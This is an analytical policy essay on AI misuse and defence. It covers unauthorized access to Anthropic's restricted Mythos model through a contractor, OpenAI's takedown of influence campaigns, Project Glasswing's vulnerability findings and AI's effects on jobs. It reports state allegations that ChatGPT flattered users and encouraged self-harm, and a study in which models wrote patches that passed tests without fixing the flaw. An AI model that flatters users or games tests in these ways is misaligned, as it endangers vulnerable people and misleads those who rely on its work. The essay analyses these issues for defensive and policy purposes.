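In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. A handful of people in a private Discord chat started using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

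The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access on 23 April, when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but that did not help against someone who came in through a supplier. David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each of 40 companies gave the model to only 100 employees, and each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing or losing their access, the chance of at least one leak would be 98%. Lindner also concluded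 that China must already have got in. That is a guess, but Anthropic could rule it out only with reliable records of who had used the model.

A guessed address should never be enough to reach a restricted model. If Anthropic had tied every session to an approved person and an approved device, the guess would probably have been useless. It could also have limited each contractor to the models their work required and set an alert for any user not on the approved list. These ordinary security measures cost far less than the protections a company needs against the theft of its weights.

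Anthropic could revoke the group's access only after someone noticed the problem, and the group apparently kept its access until journalists found out. Revocation can also affect users who have broken no rules. In June 2026 a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security company Dragos and the network supplier Cisco kept their access to the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. A public agency that relies on such a model for defence therefore needs another way of doing the same work.

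### Influence campaigns that look like office work

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America that claimed to specialise in the region's relations with India. They hired local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of the campaign seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

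The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used the model to polish articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

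A filter for dangerous content would be almost useless against most of this activity. The operators' requests look the same as those from thousands of honest people who ask ChatGPT to tidy up an article or summarise a week's work. Investigators had to identify the operators by patterns, such as one account writing under several names. Finding such patterns takes people who know how propaganda campaigns operate. OpenAI's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, previously led threat intelligence at Meta, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

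The case also shows the limits of identity checks. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the operators got round that by using VPNs, which hide a user's location. The bans may also have come late. The earliest Iranian article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, about 15 months before the announcement, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start.

OpenAI shared its findings with the authorities. It thought the campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. If that is right, losing access to ChatGPT will have slowed the operators but not stopped them. The public report may do them more harm, because editors and the centre's own employees can learn from it whom they were dealing with.

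### Harm to ordinary users

Safety frameworks cover catastrophic risks. The harm done by a chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicidal thoughts falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so companies leave such cases to their usage rules, product teams and policies on younger users.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep using it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want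 changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company conceded no system is perfect and promised to work with the states on industry-wide rules. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But in October Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The group urged OpenAI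 to limit the chatbot to adults until the company had a safe product for teenagers.

The layers that work against attackers work poorly in these cases because it is harder to decide what to do after an alarm. False alarms are less of a problem, since distress is far more common than weapon-building. If one request in 1,000 came from someone at risk, the same filter would raise about 950,000 true alarms and a million false ones. Banning a bioterrorist's account is clearly right, but banning a suicidal 15-year-old could leave them more alone. The model has to respond well in the conversation, often before any single message makes the danger clear.

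OpenAI trains Astra to encourage struggling teenagers to talk to a parent, teacher or counsellor, and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI also combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra did better than Sol in all six areas of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI built those tests from unusually hard cases and cautions that the scores do not measure how often things go wrong in normal use. Parents and courts most need to know that frequency, and a company with access to its own traffic can best measure it.

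## Giving defenders time before dangerous abilities spread

A developer that limits its model to vetted users delays the spread of a dangerous ability but can't prevent it. Rivals will build models with the same ability, and eventually one of them will publish the weights. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI director, calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

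Toner was answering people who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. Training the best model costs more each year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper, and a terrorist who wants to shut down a power grid needs only a fixed level. She imagines a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even real nuclear controls, which benefit from a physical bottleneck, have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

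Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort the work that defenders can do by when it takes effect. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can *avoid* the attack by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can *defend* against the emails by training staff and letting very few people open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, it can *remedy* the damage, for instance by having planted false documents that mislead whoever buys the stolen ones. The same scheme works for larger threats:

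| Aim | Cyberattack on a hospital or power grid | Release of a dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid: prevent or deter the attempt | Detect intruders and prosecute them across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend: stop the attempt from succeeding | Find and repair software flaws first | Spot outbreaks early and stockpile protective equipment |
| Remedy: limit the damage | Backup power, drills for restarting the grid, compensation | Produce vaccines and treatments quickly |

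Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to generate ideas and don't rank them. They want society to keep assessing risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring the effects. They point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. An adaptation buffer for AI will be far shorter.

### How long a buffer lasts

The lag of open-weight models gives one estimate of how long defenders have. AISI puts that lag at 4 to 7 months, so the buffer that began with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would end between early August and early November.

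Falling prices give another. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For a task that costs $1,000 today, that means:

- After one year: $1,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $77
- After two years: $77 ÷ 13 ≈ $6

A task that costs a million dollars, which few criminals would pay, would come down to $1,000 in about two years and eight months.

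This is only a rough guide, because Epoch measured benchmark scores, and a real attack also takes planning, patience and often human accomplices. The rate also varies a lot. The cost of scoring 75% on one science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. A low price doesn't help an attacker if every cheap model refuses the request. The buffer against a criminal gang that can easily spend $1,000 ends when someone publishes a capable model without working safeguards, though the buffer against a lone teenager may last until the price has fallen as well.

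A buffer can also end suddenly. Toner warns that someone may invent a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and nobody can recall those models. She is pessimistic about how society would cope if several such threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines smarter than themselves.

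Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by keeping model weights secure and not publishing dangerous ones, which delays the spread of dangerous abilities. They can also forecast an ability before it arrives, so that defenders can start work as soon as they believe the forecast. OpenAI gave defenders 27 days of this kind of notice with GPT-6 Astra.

### What a developer can do in that time

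The cheapest way for a developer to help is to warn governments, and specific warnings are the most useful. An official could act on a forecast that models will soon find flaws in the software that runs water pumps, with a likely date and a list of the systems to repair first, but not on a general claim that "AI will transform cybersecurity." Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI to get good at finding flaws.

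A developer can also give defenders its best model before attackers have an equivalent, and pay for security work that nobody else will fund. When the model finds a flaw in someone else's software, the developer needs to tell the owner privately, a practice called coordinated disclosure. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it, because attackers can often work out a flaw by comparing the old code with the new. If defenders have a four-month head start over attackers, a flaw that takes the full 90 days uses up three-quarters of it.

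Detection and response need support too, since some attacks will succeed. In one case that a patch would not have prevented, someone took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview helped the bank stop the fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that followed.

Biological threats are harder to prepare for than software threats, because human vulnerabilities can't be fixed with a security update. Toner, who notes that she is not an expert, tentatively suggests DNA screening, disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines or antivirals that work against many pathogens. In 2025 she already thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. A new vaccine factory can take years to build, so warnings about biological threats have to come much earlier than warnings about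 software threats. Defenders should start with measures that work against any pathogen, because they can begin these before they know which threat will arrive.

A developer can offer defenders its knowledge of what its models make easier. Anthropic has promised to advise policymakers and plans to base that advice on the most worrying routes to new weapons. It has good reason to give the advice privately, since a list of the best routes would also help an attacker, but this means outsiders can't easily check whether the advice is good. Anthropic could still publish the dates of its briefings and the kinds of defence it recommended without revealing much to an attacker.

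### Project Glasswing by its results

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of early access for defenders, because Anthropic publishes running totals. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 instead of releasing Mythos Preview to the public. It named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations access. It later added about 150 more organisations, mostly suppliers of critical infrastructure, in over 15 countries.

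Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and $4 million in donations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to the open-source security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

Anthropic reported in May that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

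Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Outsiders can follow this part of the project. A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the later ones on its dashboard:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
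| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck took a much harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its researcher Patrick Garrity used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of every finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. He counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity also found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

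The 217 and the 629 both come from Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 217 are part of the 629, which covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches. By that measure, maintainers fixed another 208 flaws in the two months when the ledger gained 15. Fixing is still slow, but the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12% between May and November.

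Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates therefore reflect untidy work but don't show that Anthropic was too slow, although VulnCheck also took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Garrity's better evidence is that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

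His criticism of quality is stronger. Anthropic's dashboard shows that outside security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, a true positive rate of 94.2%. But the firms have reviewed only about a sixth of all findings, and the confirmed ones include flaws that were already known or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and only six were confirmed, all of low severity.

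Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. The low count is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it is also the result defenders hope for when they find flaws first, and because it excludes thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not made public.

Glasswing generally did well where the organisation that received the findings owned the code and employed engineers to fix it. Mozilla's single batch of 271 fixes exceeded the 217 in the entire ledger. The ledger excludes the partners' repairs to their own products, so both sides are arguing about the part of the project where results were always likely to be worst. But much of the internet depends on the software in that part, and only about one in eight reported open-source flaws had a patch by early November, when an open-weight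 equivalent could be expected.

### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

A model can search thousands of projects for flaws at once, but people still do most of the work that follows. A security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether someone has already fixed it and writes a report. The maintainer then confirms the flaw, designs a patch that doesn't break anything else, tests it and releases it. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the update.

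Anthropic reported in May that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a volunteer who received reports of 45 genuine severe flaws and fixed them one at a time would need 90 weeks, roughly three times the longest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Anthropic also has a backlog. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it reported more than 29,000 possible flaws and about 6,000 reviews as of 8 October. Less than four weeks later, it had nearly 9,000 more possible flaws but only a few hundred more reviews. VulnCheck estimated in June, when the backlog was smaller, that clearing it would take about 2.4 years.

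In October Anthropic responded with a free service that sends maintainers reports without human review. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for all reports in bulk, though it later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. That advice is sensible, but it means this faster service is least suited to the projects with the fewest people. For projects that can't keep up, unreviewed reports mostly shift the checking from Anthropic's contractors to volunteers.

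AI can automate the repairs as well, and in some places this works. Business customers used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in the first three weeks of a new security product. But in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models try to repair six serious, complicated flaws and found that they seldom fully succeeded. The models often closed only some of the routes to an attack, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers, who work for the software company 1Password, expected poor results and chose hard cases, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, a patch that only appears to work can be worse than no patch, because people stop looking for the flaw.

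Several changes would help more than another round of scanning:

- **Send fewer and better reports.** Each should come with a working demonstration of the flaw, a realistic severity rating and a tested patch. KIberblick's own small programme checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The programme is tiny and the figures are its own, but the gap between 80% and 12% is large.
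- **Pay maintainers.** Anthropic's $4 million would come to less than $6,000 for each of the 680 projects if it were divided equally among them.
- **Get patches installed.** Anthropic advises software makers to release security fixes faster and to pester users who run old versions.
- **Use defences that don't depend on a patch.** Multifactor login, safer default settings and complete logs limit the damage from flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

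A developer should also report its success by the number of flaws patched rather than the number found. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, although patches take longer to appear.

### How OpenAI's Daybreak differs

OpenAI announced Project Daybreak in June 2026, with partners whose stated aim was to "Patch the Planet". Glasswing began with organisations Anthropic had chosen, whereas OpenAI built Daybreak around an access tier that defenders can apply for.

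The order of release also differed. Anthropic's partners got access about two months before the public, while OpenAI opened a guarded version of Astra to everyone before most defenders could use its advanced hacking functions. Defenders still have an advantage as long as the guards work, because Astra does far more for approved users. But if someone finds a serious jailbreak, attackers could get the full ability before many defenders have used it. Anthropic's arrangement protected better against this, but it left out every defender who wasn't on the list.

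OpenAI also said that it was reporting the two previously unknown flaws from Astra's testing to V8's maintainers. Every developer that tests a model's hacking ability should expect to report any new flaws found in testing, whether or not it runs a programme for defenders.

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Todd reported in October, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, that Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetted security professionals to form three tiers of access.

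### Who benefits from early access

Critics can fairly object that these programmes favour large companies. Most of Glasswing's named launch partners were among the richest firms in the world and could have paid for the help. The usual defence is that their software runs almost everywhere. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a small clinic that uses the browser gets the fix with its next update, without having to apply for anything. This is a good defence for helping companies that make widely used software, but it doesn't apply well to a bank that mainly protects its own accounts.

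Early access for partners also doesn't help organisations with old or unusual systems that no partner maintains. Each newer Glasswing partner has to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which makes sense after outsiders got into Mythos Preview through a contractor. But a small water company may fail those requirements for the same reasons it needs help. A developer could reach it through the firm that supplies its control software, or through a government agency that scans on behalf of many small utilities.

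The programmes also help the developers sell their products. Most of Anthropic's contribution is credit for using its own models. This credit costs the company less than its stated value and gets engineers used to its tools. On its page for Claude Security, a commercial product, Anthropic advertises earlier research that found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. VulnCheck suspected from the start that Glasswing was partly a marketing campaign, though VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest too.

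A useful test, from Holden Karnofsky, is whether a wish to sell more would have justified the same decision. It would have justified the credits and the famous partners, but hardly holding back a popular product for two months or publishing a ledger in which a critic could count 217 fixes. So the commercial motive probably explains the form of the help better than it explains the decision to help. Anthropic could weaken the objection by giving more of the money as cash, which a maintainer can spend on an engineer's time or on a rival's model.

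## Preparing workers and public institutions for rapid change

A developer that warns software makers about a model's hacking ability can also warn governments about its ability to do office work. Governments will find their warning harder to act on. A software maker may fix a flaw in two weeks, but a payroll clerk whose work a model now does for a few dollars could need a year to retrain, and the local employment office may not have the money for the course.

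### What a developer knows and what it can't do

Months before a launch, a developer knows roughly what its next model can do and what it plans to charge, and after the launch it can see what kinds of work people use the model for. A labour ministry may not learn that the model is affecting jobs until people start claiming benefits.

A developer doesn't see its customers' payrolls. If an insurer starts sending 10,000 claims a day through a model, the developer can't tell whether the insurer dismissed its claims staff, stopped replacing people who left or cleared a backlog. It also can't raise unemployment benefits or set wages at other companies, and it lacks the legitimacy to manage such changes alone, as Sam Bowman recognised in his checklist. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, also acknowledges that "voluntary action isn't a substitute for a government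 response".

This suggests the following division of work:

| Task | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring change | Publish usage by occupation | Compare it with payroll and tax records |
| Forecasting | Predict which tasks models will do, when and at what price | Plan budgets and services |
| Giving notice | Warn officials before a large jump in ability | Prepare employment offices |
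| Finding out what helps | Pay for trials that others run | Open public programmes to testing |
| Supporting workers | Run small pilots | Set and pay benefits for everyone |
| Public decisions | Build and test tools | Decide, and answer for the decision |

### Usage data that outsiders can check

Anthropic's Economic Index is a regular report on how people use Claude. An automated system samples conversations, labels what each one produced and matches the task to the occupation that usually does it. The match is approximate. For example, a shopkeeper who drafts an advert adds to the total for marketing.

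In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations in its chat products with sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool. Producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude worked more independently in Claude Code even when the underlying model was the same, so product design may affect how much work people hand over, though people who want to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code.

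If design matters, developers have some influence over whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, wants to test whether the company can steer its technology towards helping workers. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 people. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic recognises that this is weak evidence about workers in general. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and the survey reached only people who were still using Claude.

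Outsiders can analyse the totals that Anthropic publishes, but they can't check the labels behind them without seeing private conversations. A developer could let a national statistics office label conversations with its own system on the company's machines and take away only group totals. OpenAI did something similar for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study it wrote with outside economists. It matched some users to occupations in a secure environment that released only aggregates.

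### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

In September 2026, Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. The model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI can speed up a task, take it over, leave it alone or create a new one. The model calculates growth, wages and employment from assumptions about how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it.

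The first two columns of figures below come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, and multiplying them gives the other two:

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Workers' share | Workers' income | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion | $15.9 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

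In every scenario described in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), workers as a group earn about $20 trillion, so the owners of capital receive almost all the extra output. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12% and white-collar employment falls by more than 20%.

These scenarios are useful for planning, but Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't say which is more likely, so nobody can score them as predictions. Company leaders have made bolder predictions. Sam Altman said that customer support would be "totally gone", but he gave no date, so the forecast can never be conclusively proved wrong. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts it with continued growth in the Philippines. In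 May 2025, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That warning can be checked in May 2030, although he said only that this could happen, not that it would.

A better forecast would name an occupation, a date, a range and a probability. A developer might forecast a 70% chance that the number of US customer service workers will fall by 5–15% by the end of 2027, and later publish the result next to the original wording. Anthropic already does this for its safety goals.

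### Notice before a large jump

OpenAI gave defenders 27 days' notice that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerous, but employment offices need much longer. US law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A developer could give a labour ministry at least as much notice when tests show that a new model is much better at paid work.

For GDPval, a test published in 2025, OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare models' work with that of human experts. A developer could run such a test on an unreleased model and send officials the results for each occupation, along with the model's expected price. It would have to share this information confidentially, because it could move share prices and help rivals.

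Officials would also need to know how quickly employers adopt new models. By late 2026, 25.0% of US workplaces used AI, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Employers' predictions are therefore a useful guide, but they have recently been a little too low.

### Paying for research and trying out support

Anthropic has promised $200 million for outside research on how to prepare for AI's economic effects. Its previous programme offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 and asked for findings within six months. Anthropic admits in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) that it struggled to manage many small grants. It now prefers projects costing $5–30 million, so the fund could pay for roughly 7 to 40 of them.

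Large trials can answer questions that small studies can't, such as whether a retraining programme still works when thousands of people need it at once. Anthropic suggests testing this with a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands a programme. The company would also consider funding trials of wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job, and of long-term basic income. But Anthropic chooses the projects, and it won't directly fund anything below $1 million, which makes it hard for a small union to lead a project. The agenda dates from July 2026 and lists no awards or results. Researchers would be more independent if an outside panel chose the projects and every contract guaranteed the right to publish.

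Anthropic has also committed an initial $150 million to its own pilot, Claude Corps, which will train 1,000 people early in their careers and place them with non-profits for a year (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Corps*, 2026). It planned to start the programme in October 2026 and pay each fellow $85,000 (Constantin, *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, 2026). The first group has 100 places. Anthropic will evaluate the programme after its first year (Gamboa, *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*, 2026), so its effects can't have been measured yet.

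Claude Corps costs $150,000 per fellow in total. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI, and giving that many people the same help would cost about $31 billion. Governments could learn from Claude Corps what works, but no company is likely to pay for it on that scale. The programme also teaches non-profits to use Anthropic's own product. If there are more suitable applicants than places, Anthropic could choose among them by lottery and, two years later, compare the earnings of those who were chosen with those who weren't.

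OpenAI and Google have set larger targets. In August 2025 Google pledged $1 billion over three years, partly in cloud credits, for AI training and tools at American universities. The next month OpenAI promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Neither announcement included a measured effect on jobs or pay. Certificates only show that people finished a course, and cloud credits are even weaker evidence that students found work.

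### Tools for public decisions

Anthropic's scenario explorer lets officials enter their own assumptions about AI and see the economic results. It leaves out policy responses, so it can help a minister judge how many people might need support but not whether wage insurance would help them. It also comes from a company with a commercial interest in the results. A government should therefore keep its own model. Britain's GO-Science worked with the AI Security Institute and others to develop the scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which departments can use to test their policies.

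AI can also help officials handle more information. In 2025 the UK government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the tool sorted them into themes much as officials had. This is a good use for AI because people can check a sample of the sorting. A tool that decides who gets unemployment benefit needs much stronger safeguards, including reasons that a claimant can understand and a right to appeal to a person.

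### What the job figures show

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs. Displacement across the whole economy can show up in the unemployment rate, and so far none has on a large scale. But the rate doesn't show why people are out of work, and it doesn't count a graduate who has stopped looking or a designer who now drives a delivery van as unemployed.

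Unemployment can stay low while hiring stalls, as long as employers dismiss few people. The burden then falls on people looking for a first job. A Stanford study from August found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than expected (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*).

Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI covers May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the count is about 0.3% of the total. It includes only announced cuts that a company blamed on AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It can also be too high, because a struggling company may blame AI rather than admit to weak sales. Another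 recruitment-industry count fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over those months, so the reasons companies give must depend on more than what AI can do.

Some companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI that doesn't yet do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm produces that second count, has argued that the money for those roles is going to AI, whether or not AI replaces the people in them. Goldman's own model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That figure is meant to include people whom companies never hired, but it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Goldman also found that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off copywriters can take them.

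Call centres are a narrower test of AI's effect on jobs, because chatbots do much the same work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The timing is consistent with AI as a cause, but the data can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of better websites or weaker demand.

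The Philippines shows why a global total isn't enough. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is fuelling the expansion. Both findings can be right if rich countries are losing jobs both to chatbots and to the Philippines. The Philippine figure also covers much more than call centres.

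Researchers could learn more by comparing similar employers that adopted AI at different times. Developers know when each business customer started using their AI and how much it uses, so they could help statistics offices match those dates to payroll records.

### Ordinary adjustment or mass displacement

People who expect an ordinary adjustment to AI point out that earlier technologies also removed tasks and created others, and that businesses took years to reorganise around those technologies. Some economists who reviewed Anthropic's economic model doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some considered its extreme scenario a thought experiment.

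Those who expect mass displacement reply that AI may also learn the new tasks, and faster than people can retrain. Amodei expects AI to cause larger and longer disruption than past technologies did (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). In July, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and urged policymakers to support research and create guardrails.

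The figures so far fit ordinary adjustment better, but they are a poor guide to the next recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace that share of workers and finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Anthropic's model leaves out business cycles, so it would not capture this pattern. The effects are also spreading. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Goldman described them in August as limited to a few industries, but by late October saw them in finance, telecoms and administrative services.

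Even ordinary adjustment can do lasting harm. Displaced workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and finding a new job takes about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

If the adjustment is ordinary, developers should mainly publish good data, help customers retrain staff and avoid frightening students away from useful careers. If mass displacement is coming, they should also pay for trials of long-term income support now, accept higher taxes and help customers introduce automation gradually. Anthropic's policy framework is meant to cover both cases. It recommends training grants and wage insurance at about 5% unemployment, and much larger unemployment benefits at 10%. Beyond that, it considers basic income and new ways of sharing AI's profits.

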